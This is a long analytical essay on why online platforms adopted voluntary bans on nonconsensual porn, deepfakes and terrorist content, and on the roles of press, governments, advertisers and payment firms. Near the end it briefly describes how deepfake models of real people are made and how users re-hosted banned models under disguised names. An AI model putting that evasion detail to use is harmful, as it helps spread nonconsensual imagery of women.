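Pornhub told Motherboard on 6 February that deepfakes, like revenge porn, were nonconsensual and therefore already violated its terms of service. It promised to remove any it became aware of. Twitter said it would suspend the accounts that first posted such videos and any accounts dedicated to spreading them, according to The Next Web's *Twitter, Pornhub and other platforms ban AI-generated celebrity porn* (2018). The Next Web named Reddit as one of the largest sites that had not yet banned them.

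Reddit closed the forum the same day, at around 1 p.m. Eastern time, citing its policy against involuntary pornography. It updated that policy at the same time, creating separate rules for involuntary pornography and sexual content involving minors, which a single rule had covered before. Reddit said it wanted to be a more welcoming place. Forums for non-pornographic deepfakes stayed open.

These companies could act quickly partly because they already had rules about consent. In 2015, Reddit had to give up its principle of leaving legal content alone, but by 2018 it only had to decide that its existing rule covered faked images, or amend that rule slightly. Pornhub did not have to change the wording of its rule. A company without such a rule would probably have taken longer under the same pressure.

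The pressure came mainly from reporters. Pornhub and Reddit gave their explanations to Motherboard, which had been covering the forum since December. When a reporter asks whether a rule against nonconsensual pornography covers deepfakes, a company must either say it does or defend an exception in public.

Reddit's treatment of older forums also suggests that publicity mattered more than the harm. On 7 February it closed r/CelebFakes and r/YouTubeFakes, where users had for years posted pornographic pictures with celebrities' faces pasted in by hand. One user's complaint in DW was, in effect, that Reddit was enforcing its rules because of the attention and should admit it. That guess isn't proof, but it is hard to see what else had changed for r/CelebFakes that week.

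No law specifically on deepfakes was close, but governments' interest in other online abuses gave the companies reason to look responsible. Fortune had reported in November 2017 on a federal bill to criminalize posting explicit photographs without permission. Congress was also considering SESTA, a bill to reduce Section 230's protection in sex trafficking cases, and the European Commission wanted platforms to police hate speech better. In Stanford CIS's *The Sex Trafficking Fight Could Take Down a Bedrock Tech Law*, Citron called this "an amazing convergence of interest" in how technology companies worked.

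### Testing the explanations against the dates

The table shows what came before each of the main steps. It omits Facebook and Instagram, which mostly clarified existing rules.

| Step | Bad press | Moves by other companies | Legal events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 24 February 2015 | Photograph scandal almost six months earlier | Blogger's announcement the day before | Bollaert verdict three weeks earlier, Harris's meeting a day after it |
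| Twitter, 11 March 2015 | Leaked memo in February | Reddit's announcement 15 days earlier | Harris's bills nine days earlier |
| Google Search, 19 June 2015 | No single scandal | Twitter's rule 100 days earlier | Federal bill in preparation for a year |
| Microsoft, 22 July 2015 | No single scandal | Google's announcement 33 days earlier | Federal bill expected that month |
| Five companies, week to 7 February 2018 | Coverage of deepfakes since December | Bans within about a week of one another | Bills on related subjects, none on deepfakes |

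Bad press is the best explanation for the 2018 bans. It also explains Twitter's actions in 2015, but it does not fit Google or Microsoft well, and Reddit had resisted the pressure when its press coverage was at its worst.

Twitter in 2015 and Reddit in 2018 plausibly imitated other companies. Once several companies have banned something, reporters can name those that have not. A ban also loses a company fewer users, because those who dislike it have fewer places to go. Blogger and Reddit made their 2015 announcements one day apart, which is too short a gap for imitation, and Reddit's staff had already discussed the change at a company meeting.

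The bans came soon after legal events in 2015, but this is very weak evidence that the companies feared a law, because there were many such events that year. Besides those in the table, Bollaert was sentenced on 3 April, and the operator of a similar website pleaded no contest on 8 May and went to jail on 8 June. A company that picked a date at random between early February and late July would have acted within about five weeks of some legal event.

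The pressures were also linked. Citron advised the platforms and helped Harris launch her task force, while Franks worked with Google and with Speier. An executive who met either of them would have heard about both victims and possible laws from the same person, and would have struggled to say afterwards which had been more persuasive.

### Reputation or fear of the law

There is a good case that reputation alone can produce such bans. No company in either year faced a law that required it to remove the images, and Section 230 blocked most state laws that might have done so. By most accounts Harris made no threats, and her bills targeted the people who posted images and aimed to help the police. In 2018, five competing companies banned a new kind of content about two months after the first press report, more than a year before any state law named it. Theories of pre-emption predict that companies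 will wait until a law becomes a serious prospect, but these companies acted earlier.

Events in New York in June 2018 complicate this account. The state assembly had passed a bill that would have made it a crime to share intimate images without consent and let victims sue websites that hosted the images. The Internet Association, a lobbying group whose members included Google, pressed lawmakers about the provision on websites on the day of the expected vote, and the session ended without a vote. The association said its members already worked to stop such abuse. A Google spokesperson declined to comment but sent reporters a link to the company's policy on revenge porn.

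Companies that had voluntarily banned these images still opposed being liable for them, and cited their voluntary efforts as an argument. This is consistent with adopting bans to pre-empt legislation, but it does not prove that Google adopted its 2015 policy for that reason. A company can adopt a rule to protect its reputation and later use it to argue against a law. The companies' opposition suggests that they valued their legal immunity highly, and that even a distant threat to it may have influenced them.

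A separate objection, whatever the motive, is that the bans did little. They came late. By then, Jacobs had been asking for help since 2012 and r/CelebFakes had been running for years. They were also narrow. Reddit and Twitter, like Google, often removed only a link to a picture on another website. Motherboard compared the approach to Whac-A-Mole.

The companies left victims to find and report each picture. Twitter also said it would ask people to verify that they were the person shown. HuffPost notes that in 2017, two years after Facebook restated its rule, a news outlet found Marines sharing nude photographs of servicewomen on the site.

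The companies had a reason to rely on complaints, since consent is hard to judge from a picture. Motherboard conceded that handling cases one by one might be the best option short of banning all nudity. According to Stanford CIS's *Reddit Has Banned Revenge Porn. Sort Of*, Citron thought Reddit had struck roughly the right balance because it took victims at their word when it could have demanded a police report. Victims also no longer had to rely on copyright to get images removed.

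The objection is right about what the bans achieved, and it also weakens the case for reputation. If reputation motivated the bans, it produced rules that burdened platforms very little and left most of the work to victims, so we cannot infer that it would also have produced burdensome ones. Pornhub's later history supports this caution. The site prohibited nonconsensual videos in 2018 but deleted most of its library only when card networks withdrew in 2020.

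### The companies that did nothing

All of these histories concern companies that eventually acted. The stolen photographs first appeared on 4chan, and deepfake makers also used the video host Sendvid, but reporters credited neither site with a ban. Bollaert would never have voluntarily banned the images from his website, Ugotposted.com, because its business depended on them.

Case histories of bans leave out the companies that refused to adopt them, so they can't show how often pressure works. Suppose sixty websites faced similar criticism in 2015 and six adopted rules. Newspapers would report six bans, and a reader could easily conclude that criticism usually succeeds, although it failed nine times out of ten. Studying the companies that refused would be especially useful because we could see whether they lost users, advertisers or investors as a result.

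Reddit is a partial exception, since reporters covered its refusal in September 2014 as closely as its later reversal. A historian whose account ended in October 2014 would have counted it as a company that bad press could not influence. To estimate how often voluntary bans follow pressure, researchers would have to choose platforms before knowing which ones had acted, and follow all of them for several years.

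## Case histories: removal of terrorist content

In 2008 a US senator asked YouTube to remove Al-Qaeda's videos but had no law to threaten it with, and YouTube refused most of the request. In 2016 and 2017 European governments threatened YouTube and three other companies with penalties, and the companies conceded far more. Other things had changed by then, including the rise of Islamic State, which recruited heavily on social media, so the comparison doesn't show how much the threat mattered.

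### YouTube and Senator Lieberman in 2008

On 19 May 2008, Joseph Lieberman wrote to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt. Lieberman, who had introduced the video game ratings bill in the 1990s, now chaired the Senate's homeland security committee. He wanted YouTube to enforce its existing rules against gratuitous violence and hate speech, and to remove every video made by a group on the State Department's list of terrorist organisations, including videos that broke none of YouTube's rules.

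Google refused the second demand the next day, replying that YouTube "defends everyone's right to express unpopular points of view" (The Hill, *Google to Lieberman*, 2008). Citron (2018), in *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep*, counts this as a defeat for Lieberman but notes that YouTube took down 80 videos under its own rules.

By September 2008, Senator Joe Lieberman had won further concessions from YouTube. The site had banned inciting others to commit violent acts and had removed hundreds of videos of attacks on American soldiers, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Google Tightens Standards for YouTube Videos in Response to Lieberman’s Pressure*. The committee had an interest in crediting Lieberman, its chairman, but *Lieberman Takes on Terrorism Videos on YouTube* (Levy, 2008) also called the outcome a partial victory.

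The committee's spokeswoman told Levy that Lieberman had no plans for a law requiring sites to remove such videos. A House bill from the year before had only recommended that sites act. American courts would probably have struck down anything stronger, because the First Amendment protects calls for violence unless the violence is intended, likely and imminent.

In the inequality, the probability of a law was close to zero whatever Google did. Google still made the easy changes, which suggests that criticism from a prominent senator was enough to get a narrow rule within four months. It refused to ban videos based on who had made them, which would have meant giving up a principle.

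### The EU code and the shared database

In January 2015, gunmen killed twelve people in an attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. President François Hollande called for a law that would make platforms criminally liable for their users' extremist content, and his interior minister then met the companies in Silicon Valley. Europe could plausibly carry out such a threat because some EU countries already banned hate speech and extremist expression, and European law has no heavy presumption against restricting speech.

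The companies were already removing content at the request of the police. A British police unit had 249,091 items removed between 2010 and 2015, and officials said the companies were so cooperative that the unit did not need to send formal notices. Governments now wanted faster and more systematic removal.

In December 2015 the European Commission, the EU's executive, began talks with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube on terrorist material and hate speech. On 31 May 2016 the four companies agreed to a code of conduct on illegal hate speech, in which they promised to prohibit incitement to violence or hatred against protected groups. According to the European Commission's *Fighting illegal online hate speech* (2016), they also promised to review most reports within 24 hours. A company would first check a reported post against its own terms of service, and would check it against the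 law only where necessary.

Google said it had always prohibited illegal hate speech and already had an efficient way of reviewing complaints, according to Fortune (2016). Twitter had more to change, because it had long refused to ban hate speech for fear of censoring too much.

Two digital rights groups, European Digital Rights and Access Now, attended early meetings, but the Commission excluded them from the negotiations over the code. They withdrew, objecting that the code "downgrades the law to a second-class status" behind the companies' own rules.

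The shared database of hashes followed a similar course. Executives rejected the idea when it came up in mid-2016. They said there was no clear agreement on what counted as terrorist speech, and they worried that governments would use the database to silence critics. Microsoft was more open to it and was already funding Hany Farid, a computer scientist who had helped develop its software for recognising images of child abuse.

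On 5 December 2016, the same four companies announced that they would build the database after all. The next day the Commission published its first review of the hate speech code, in which it criticised the companies for removing too little too slowly. The justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, warned that they would have to act quickly to convince her that "the non-legislative approach can work".

Citron believes the companies timed their announcement to soften the review, which they surely knew was coming. She cites no internal documents, but the executives' original objections remained after those six months, so it is reasonable to look for an outside cause.

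Sharing the database required little of the companies. They limited it to the "most extreme and egregious" images and videos, and each company could still decide what to do about a match.

### Citron's case that this was coercion

Citron argues that these changes can only be understood as government coercion, no matter how often officials call them voluntary. She compares them with companies' earlier rules on hate speech and intimate images. In interviews in 2010 and 2011, safety staff told her and a colleague that their companies banned hate speech out of social responsibility and to satisfy advertisers and advocacy groups. The companies' definitions of hate speech varied widely. On intimate images, campaigners could only rally public opinion, and the companies took years to respond. European governments had much more power, because they could pass laws harsh enough to make hosting any user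 posts prohibitively expensive.

Citron accepts that removing beheading videos and recruitment material faster could prevent attacks, but she objects that governments changed what people could say without passing a law. A court can usually order a platform to block a post only in the court's own country, whereas a company's terms of service apply worldwide. American courts limit this kind of informal pressure. In 2015 an appeals court ordered an injunction against an Illinois sheriff who had written to credit card companies pressing them to cut off Backpage, a classified advertising site.

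She also predicts "censorship creep", meaning that a system built to remove one kind of speech will gradually expand to others. Vague definitions and secrecy about how companies apply them make this easier. Jourová's complaints about the companies already covered "online radicalisation" and "fake news" as well as illegal hate speech. A British minister had argued in 2014 that platforms should block "unsavoury" material even if it was legal.

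Citron contrasts this with the older database of child abuse images, which has not expanded to other material. Child abuse images are easy to define, whereas a violent video may be propaganda or news depending on its context. An expert organisation, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, also manages the hashes in the older database.

Her comparison with intimate images is too simple. Legislators in Washington and several states were working on bills about those images when Google and Microsoft acted in 2015, so the companies faced more than market pressure. Legal threats also did not produce quicker results. Almost 17 months passed between the Charlie Hebdo attack and the EU code, compared with six months between the celebrity photograph scandal and Reddit's ban. The best evidence for coercion is that four companies accepted the same definition and deadline on the same day,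 in an agreement with the European Commission, which could propose a law.

### The advertisers' boycott

A rival explanation is that advertisers forced the change. In March 2017, brands discovered their advertisements running alongside extremist videos on YouTube. MarTech's *Timeline* gives the sequence. On 16 March, the Guardian reported that it had withdrawn its own advertising and that the British government had summoned Google. The next day Google promised advertisers more control, and on 20 March it apologised. AT&T and Johnson & Johnson withdrew their advertising that week, and more than 250 advertisers eventually did so.

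Google responded within a day, far faster than it had responded to any government, but it mostly changed how it handled advertising. In *Expanded safeguards for advertisers*, it promised to remove advertisements from more hateful content and to give brands better controls. It said only that YouTube was "taking a hard look" at which videos to allow.

An airline whose advertisement plays before an Islamic State video wants its advertisement kept off that video. Google can do this without removing the video, by no longer selling advertising on it. A government that fears recruitment wants the video removed. Because advertisers and governments were pressing for different things, their effects are easier to tell apart.

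| Date | Pressure at the time | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2016 | French calls for criminal liability; talks with the Commission | Four companies agreed to the EU code |
| 5 December 2016 | Critical Commission review due the next day | The same four announced the shared database |
| 17–21 March 2017 | Advertisers leaving YouTube; British government summoned Google | Google tightened its advertising rules |
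| 30 March 2017 | Meeting with the British home secretary after the Westminster attack | The same four promised a joint forum |
| 18 June 2017 | Britain and France threatening fines; months of complaints from advertisers | Google announced four steps against terrorist content |
| 26 June 2017 | German bill on fines close to passing | The same four founded GIFCT |

The boycott cannot explain the code or the database, because both came before it. It is also a poor explanation for the forum, because the advertisers were leaving Google, but Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter joined too.

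Government pressure better explains the forum. On 22 March a man killed five people in an attack at Westminster, and the home secretary, Amber Rudd, called the four companies to a meeting. They committed to a cross-industry forum and to new tools for removing propaganda, according to the Home Office (2017). Rudd had also attacked encrypted messaging, because the killer had used WhatsApp shortly before the attack. The companies' joint letter did not mention encryption, as City A.M.'s *Google, Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft respond to Amber Rudd* pointed out. Even under a credible threat, the companies made only the concession that was easier for them.

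Google's June announcement is harder to attribute. After further attacks, Theresa May and Emmanuel Macron had threatened to fine companies that failed to remove extremist propaganda. They also wanted companies to use automation to stop such material from appearing, instead of waiting for users to report it. Google's *Four steps we’re taking today to fight terrorism online* promised to:

1. Put more engineers to work on software that identifies terrorist videos.
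2. Add 50 expert organisations to the 63 whose reports YouTube already prioritised, and give them grants.
3. Put warnings on inflammatory religious or supremacist videos that did not clearly break the rules, and stop recommending them or running advertisements on them.
4. Use targeted advertising to direct potential recruits to videos that rebut terrorist propaganda.

The first step gave May and Macron part of what they wanted. The third suited advertisers because it took the advertisements off the videos, though it left the videos up. The Counter Extremism Project's *Under Fire From EU Regulators and Advertisers, Google Discusses Fighting Terrorism Online* credited both the politicians and the advertisers, which seems right.

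About a month later, YouTube reported in *An update on our commitment to fight terror content online* that the new software had more than doubled the number of videos it removed for violent extremism. The company took down over 75% of these videos before anyone had flagged them. YouTube had probably been missing many such videos, though it did not report how many of the extra removals were mistakes.

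The dates are only limited evidence of why the companies acted, for two reasons. Terrorist attacks alarmed the public as well as governments, and the companies may have been responding partly to the public. The British government was also one of the advertisers that left YouTube, as SiliconANGLE's *How YouTube plans to prevent ads from appearing on controversial videos* (2017) reported, so Google faced threats from it as both a regulator and a customer in the same week.

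### The forum, Christchurch and the one-hour rule

In the Home Office's *Breaking news* (2017), Rudd welcomed the founding of GIFCT and linked it to her March meeting. Governments kept pressing the companies. Within two days, Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand agreed to send the four companies a joint letter urging further action, according to the Home Office's *Home Secretary visits Canada for Five Country Ministerial* (2017). On 30 June Germany passed its law, which set fines of tens of millions of euros for companies that failed to remove hate speech quickly.

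The companies may also have hoped to prevent an EU law on terrorist content, but they failed. In September 2018, fifteen months after they founded the forum, the Commission proposed a regulation requiring platforms to remove such content within an hour of an official order.

While the EU was debating a law on terrorist content online, a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019 and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Two months later, French president Emmanuel Macron and New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, launched the Christchurch Call in Paris. Governments and technology companies pledged to work against terrorist content online, and the companies promised to do more to prevent uploads and reduce the risks of livestreaming. The Call has no penalties. The US government declined to join at first, citing free speech, but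 joined in 2021.

The EU adopted its regulation in April 2021, and the rules have applied since June 2022. An authority in any member state can order a platform to remove an item of terrorist content, and the platform must remove it or block it throughout the EU within one hour of receiving the order. Companies that persistently fail to comply face fines of up to 4% of their worldwide turnover.

The voluntary measures may still have delayed the law or made it milder. More than six years passed between Hollande's call for legislation and the regulation, which does not require platforms to search everything their users post. But nobody can observe what the EU would have done if the companies had refused to cooperate.

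The regulation also addresses some of Citron's objections. The order must come from a public authority, and both the platform and the person who posted the material can challenge it in court. Material published for journalism, education, art or research is exempt. But the one-hour deadline leaves a small company almost no time to question an order before complying.

### What goes into the database now

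Christchurch also changed the forum's work. GIFCT created a procedure for attacks that the perpetrator films, and it now treats its response to Christchurch as the prototype. GIFCT revised the procedure in September 2025. It works as follows:

1. GIFCT and its members learn of an attack and find that the attacker or an accomplice has filmed or livestreamed it.
2. The forum's Operating Board, made up of member companies, formally decides whether to activate the procedure.
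3. GIFCT informs its members and the relevant governments, and members add hashes of the footage to the database under a label for that attack.
4. Members check uploads for matches as usual, and a member can keep up a copy that is part of a news report.

GIFCT's wider emergency framework also covers attacks without such footage. GIFCT used it 14 times in 2025, but only two of those cases, stabbings in Finland and Russia, led members to share hashes.

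A single attack can produce many hashes because an altered copy can have a different hash from the original. Footage from Christchurch accounts for 90,772 hashes, and a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, accounts for 119,764.

Citron was right that the category would widen. The database originally covered only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for Al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In 2019 GIFCT added footage that attackers recorded of their own violence. After a review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda, and it no longer follows any single government's list.

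About 92% of hashes now have a label describing the behaviour in the content. Roughly three quarters of these labels are for glorification of terrorist acts, the sort of vague term that worried Citron, and only 2% are for imminent, credible threats.

However, the widening of GIFCT's criteria so far is easy to defend. The Christchurch killer's video would not have qualified under the original criteria, because he did not belong to a listed group. The criteria still concern terrorism and violent extremism, and do not include the pornography or footage of political protests that Citron feared governments might ask companies to add.

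The hashes that members add to the GIFCT database are harder to check. Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database, and by the end of 2025 members had given feedback on about 2% of the hashes.

It is also unclear how much new material the database is gaining. Members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but GIFCT counted about 408,000 distinct items in both that year's report and the previous one. Most of the new hashes may have been for copies of known items, or deletions may have offset additions.

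### X leaves the forum

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. According to the Khaleej Times, The Sunday Times reported in August 2024 that members of the forum believed X's place on the board was undermining the forum's credibility. Researchers at the Community Security Trust, a British charity that combats antisemitism, had found propaganda from Hamas, Hezbollah and Palestinian Islamic Jihad on X within ten minutes.

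By the time GIFCT (2025) published its report for 2024, X was no longer on the board, which consisted of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube. X then gave up its membership in 2025. GIFCT said X wanted to focus on its internal safety work.

The forum has kept growing without X. It had 33 members at the end of 2024 and 44 by November 2026, when GIFCT (2026) also reported a record number of emergency activations. Discord and the streaming service Twitch joined the board for 2026. To join the forum, a company must publicly prohibit terrorist activity, regularly publish figures on its removals and commit to respecting human rights.

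Members do not necessarily use the database. The 2025 report names 23 services that use it or are preparing to, and some of them belong to the same company. The list does not include TikTok, Snap or Anthropic, which all joined that year.

X's departure shows the weakness of a voluntary scheme. The forum could not stop one of its largest members from leaving at a time when researchers were easily finding terrorist propaganda on X. X can still remove such material under its own rules, so leaving does not prove that it enforces them less. It must also still follow the one-hour rule in the EU.

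## Natural experiments: what happened when payment firms withdrew

Visa and Mastercard stopped handling Pornhub's payments in December 2020, and four days later the site removed most of its videos. They had a great deal to withhold from Pornhub, whereas GIFCT had nothing to withhold from X when X left. The card companies cut off one company on a known date and left its competitors alone, so economists could treat the episode as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but that affected some companies and not others. In 2025 a payment processor cut off Civitai, a site where people share AI image models.

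### How a refusal stops card sales

A card payment passes through several companies:

1. The buyer enters card details on the merchant's site. The merchant's payment processor, such as Stripe, passes them to the acquirer, a bank that accepts card payments on the merchant's behalf.
2. The acquirer sends the request to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard.
3. The network passes it to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines the payment.
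4. If the bank approves, the money travels back through the network and the acquirer to the processor, which pays the merchant.

Any of these companies can stop a sale by refusing to process it. A site that loses its processor can look for another, but the new one will work under the same network rules. If the site loses both Visa and Mastercard, it has no comparable alternative. The networks mostly deal with merchants indirectly, by holding acquirers responsible for the merchants they sign up. They can fine acquirers, so acquirers and processors have good reason to avoid sites that might break the rules.

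Payment firms do not always enforce their written rules. 404 Media's *Stripe forbids sex work but profits from non consensual porn* reported that Stripe was still doing business with Civitai and a similar service, Mage, even though Stripe's policy clearly excluded adult content.

### Pornhub in December 2020

The events took ten days:

- **4 December.** The New York Times published "The Children of Pornhub", a column by Nicholas Kristof alleging that the site hosted videos of rape and of children. Input's *Pornhub just nuked millions of unverified videos following backlash* gives the date. Visa and Mastercard said they would investigate.
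- **8 December.** Pornhub announced that only verified users could upload videos. It also banned downloads and promised more moderation.
- **10 December.** Mastercard ended the use of its cards on the site, saying it had confirmed unlawful content there. Visa suspended its cards before finishing its own investigation, according to Fortune's *Visa, Mastercard won’t allow charges for services on Pornhub* (2020).
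- **14 December.** Pornhub removed existing videos from unverified uploaders. The count fell from about 13.5 million on Sunday to 4.7 million on Monday morning, as SiliconANGLE's *Pornhub has just removed the majority of its videos* (2020) reported, and to 2.9 million by Wednesday.

Pornhub made its first changes before the card networks withdrew, so bad press and the threat of an investigation were enough to make it adopt a stricter rule on new uploads. But that rule left more than 13 million old videos in place, and Pornhub removed those only after it could no longer take card payments through the networks.

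The networks themselves seem to have been responding to the press. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, had met with both of them earlier that year and asked them to stop processing Pornhub's payments. Both networks stopped only after the column was published, and did so within six days.

In a blog post quoted by SiliconANGLE, Pornhub complained that it was being targeted because it was a pornography site, and blamed the same forces that had attacked Playboy and sex education for decades. It said the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had found 118 videos of child sexual abuse on Pornhub in three years, while Facebook had reported removing 84 million posts with such content. The comparison is unfair to Facebook, a much larger company, because Facebook's figure came from searching its own service, while Pornhub's covered only what an outside charity happened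 to find.

The purge was a crude way to remove abuse because Pornhub chose videos by who had uploaded them, not by what they showed. Some performers complained that the site removed videos that followed its rules, restored them when asked, and then disabled them again. In *What content did Pornhub remove?*, Thompson found that 56% of a sample of 218,000 videos from 2008 to 2018 were gone almost two years after the purge. The site had given up some of its most popular material. Among the videos from 2018, the missing ones typically had about two and a half times as many views as those still up.

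In June 2021 Pornhub had about 3.3 million videos, only 13% more than just after the purge, so it had not brought the deleted library back. The 2020 rule on verifying uploaders lasted, but it did not establish that everyone in a video had agreed to appear, and Pornhub took more than four years to address this gap. According to *Pornhub to remove content failing verification requirements by end-June* (Tar, 2025), Pornhub was preparing in May 2025 to delete all videos without identity and consent checks for the performers. Campaigners credited this step to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

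### Where the visitors went

*Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets* (Madio, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) measured how the purge affected traffic. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at affected sites with the change over the same period at unaffected sites.

Suppose visits to Pornhub fell from 100 to 55 while visits to news and entertainment sites fell from 100 to 95. Pornhub lost 45 visits, but it would probably have lost 5 anyway, so the estimated effect is a loss of 40. The method assumes that visits to Pornhub and to the other sites would have changed in the same way if nothing had happened. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two followed similar trends beforehand.

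Madio and colleagues used data on daily visits to 48 adult video sites in eight countries, including the United States, Britain and Germany, from mid-2020 to mid-2021. They compared these sites with about 300 news, social media and entertainment sites. They estimated separate effects for the sites of MindGeek, Pornhub's owner at the time, and for other adult sites. They let the effects vary by week and controlled for holidays and for lasting differences between sites and countries.

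MindGeek's traffic fell by an estimated 41% within a month, with estimates from other versions of the model ranging from 37% to 51%. Visitors left even though about 3 million videos remained. Madio has since written that the traffic never fully recovered.

The rivals gained slowly, by a little over 1% a week. The paper's summary gives their growth in percentages, whereas slides that Madio and colleagues presented in January 2025 give it in visits:

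| Sites | Change in traffic (paper) | Change in daily visits (slides) |
|---|---|---|
| MindGeek, within a month | −41% | −25 to −28 million |
| Mainstream rivals, over six months | +10% | +27 to +43 million |
| Fringe sites, over six months | +55% | +6 to +7 million |

The fringe sites grew fastest, but they started small. Madio and colleagues describe most of them as infringing copyright and often malicious.

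The two sets of figures for mainstream rivals are inconsistent. If a gain of 27 million visits were a 10% rise, these rivals would have started with 270 million visits a day, about four times MindGeek's traffic, even though MindGeek was the largest company in the market. The estimates probably come from different versions of the model. If the rivals were about as large as MindGeek, a 10% rise would be about 6 or 7 million visits, and rivals and fringe sites together would have absorbed about half of what MindGeek lost. By the slides' figures, the two groups gained more than MindGeek lost. Displacement was clearly large, but whether it offset half of the loss or all of it is uncertain.

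Visitors found the other sites through search engines and through aggregators, which list videos from many sites. MindGeek responded by filing more copyright complaints to remove rivals' videos from search results. Viewers moved to the two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, but both had almost the same number of videos before and after the purge, so the deleted library was apparently not re-uploaded there.

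These results have some weaknesses as evidence about the ban. The scandal, the loss of card payments, the end of downloads and the purge all happened within ten days, and any of them could have driven visitors away. News sites may also be a poor comparison, because that winter included a contested American election and the attack on the Capitol. Traffic doesn't measure abuse, since many unverified videos were lawful or merely pirated, and a visitor who moved to another site was not necessarily looking for a video of a rape. A woman whose video Pornhub removed may have benefited greatly even if its former viewers were now watching other videos on other sites.

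The traffic figures do show that Pornhub accepted a rule that badly hurt its business. It removed four fifths of its videos and lost around two fifths of its visits, whereas Reddit's 2015 ban meant handling about three requests a week. Pornhub accepted these losses even though such sites also earn money from advertising, which does not depend on viewers paying by card.

### Whether a law displaces users too

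Users might have moved to other sites because a private company had restricted only one, whereas a law would have covered them all. American laws on age checks allow a comparison. Since 2023, 25 states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub blocked access in nearly all of these states, but XVideos and XNXX, whose owner is in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws.

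Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed browsing on about 555,000 computers and phones from 2022 to 2024. They compared devices in 15 states with new restrictions against devices in states where Pornhub was still available. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites:

- 50 hours were already on sites that ignored the laws, and continued as before.
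- 30 hours continued on the restricted sites, probably through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location.
- 10 hours moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the laws.
- 10 hours stopped.

The laws therefore ended only about a fifth of the viewing on the sites that obeyed them. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* found that Google searches for Pornhub, the main compliant site, fell by 51% within three months, while searches for a noncompliant one rose by 48%. Search data alone would make displacement look larger than Brown and colleagues found, because many people who seemed to have left Pornhub were still using it through a VPN.

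Unlike Madio and colleagues, Brown and colleagues found no meaningful move to fringe sites. One likely reason is that users in Texas could still watch everything on Pornhub through a VPN, but a VPN couldn't restore the videos removed in 2020. Brown and colleagues also measured only about the first eight weeks after each block, while the gains that Madio and colleagues found built up over six months.

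Their panel was unrepresentative of viewers. Desktop and laptop computers made up 87% of its devices, although most of Pornhub's American visits come from phones, and the software did not record private browsing. The panel also included no children, whom the laws were meant to protect. The VPN estimate is indirect because it is based on the time people still spent on sites that had blocked their state.

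Laws and payment firms displaced users in much the same way, because in both cases popular competitors stayed open. A law has the advantage that a state can then enforce it against those competitors. Florida, for example, has sued XVideos and XNXX.

### Civitai loses its processor

Civitai's users share image models, including small add-ons called LoRAs that teach a general model to draw a particular person or style. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on the site at the end of 2024, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. Of some 2,000 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models, 96% depicted women. Making such a model could take as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a powerful home computer.

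Civitai already prohibited sexual pictures of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that the rule covered pictures on the site, not what a model could produce after someone downloaded it. A user could advertise a model of an actress with clothed pictures, and others could download it and make pornography of her on their own computers.

Payment companies demanded much more than closing that loophole. According to Civitai (2025), they told the site in January 2025 to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments. In April, the site banned several kinds of content, including incest and some fetishes. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped people from earning money from it, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported.

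This did not satisfy the processor. On 20 May, Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that card payments would end that Friday, but the processor left a day early. Civitai encouraged users to buy annual memberships while they could and promised to accept cryptocurrency and direct bank transfers.

On 22 May, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, even innocent ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) gives the example of fan art of Indiana Jones with Harrison Ford's face. The company said the "specialist payment partners" it was negotiating with required the change that week. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed.

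Pressure from payment firms explains Civitai's ban better than the Take It Down Act, a new American law, does. The Act gave platforms a year to prepare and did not require them to delete a harmless model of Harrison Ford. It may still have influenced Civitai indirectly by making payment companies more nervous about deepfakes.

Civitai never accepted the main demand. It kept adult content on its original site and went without ordinary card payments. The number of people buying its on-site currency fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October it relaunched a separate site without adult content, Civitai Green, where Stripe handled card payments.

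The two decisions fit the inequality. Civitai kept adult content, which was central to its business, because removing it could have cost more than losing card payments. It gave up models of real people, which earned little directly. Users had tipped the makers of celebrity models only about $1,500 in total. Civitai's losses also depended on how many customers paid by card, and losing card payments may hurt a frontier AI developer with large business customers less.

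Civitai kept its ban on content depicting real people after the payment processor that had pressed for changes withdrew. Some users asked the company to reverse its earlier restrictions, since the restrictions had not prevented the loss of card payments. Civitai refused because reversing them would have ended its talks with other processors. A company may therefore keep a rule in the hope of gaining a new supplier.

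### Where the banned models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to data that researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic gave to 404 Media. Users had started saving copies before the ban, coordinating on Discord. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the models were on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the number deleted.

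The uploaders gave the models names such as "Test model", so a search on Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find them. They also built a website where people could enter a deleted model's name, old address or hash to get a link to the copy. Platforms also use hashes to find banned files. Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions.

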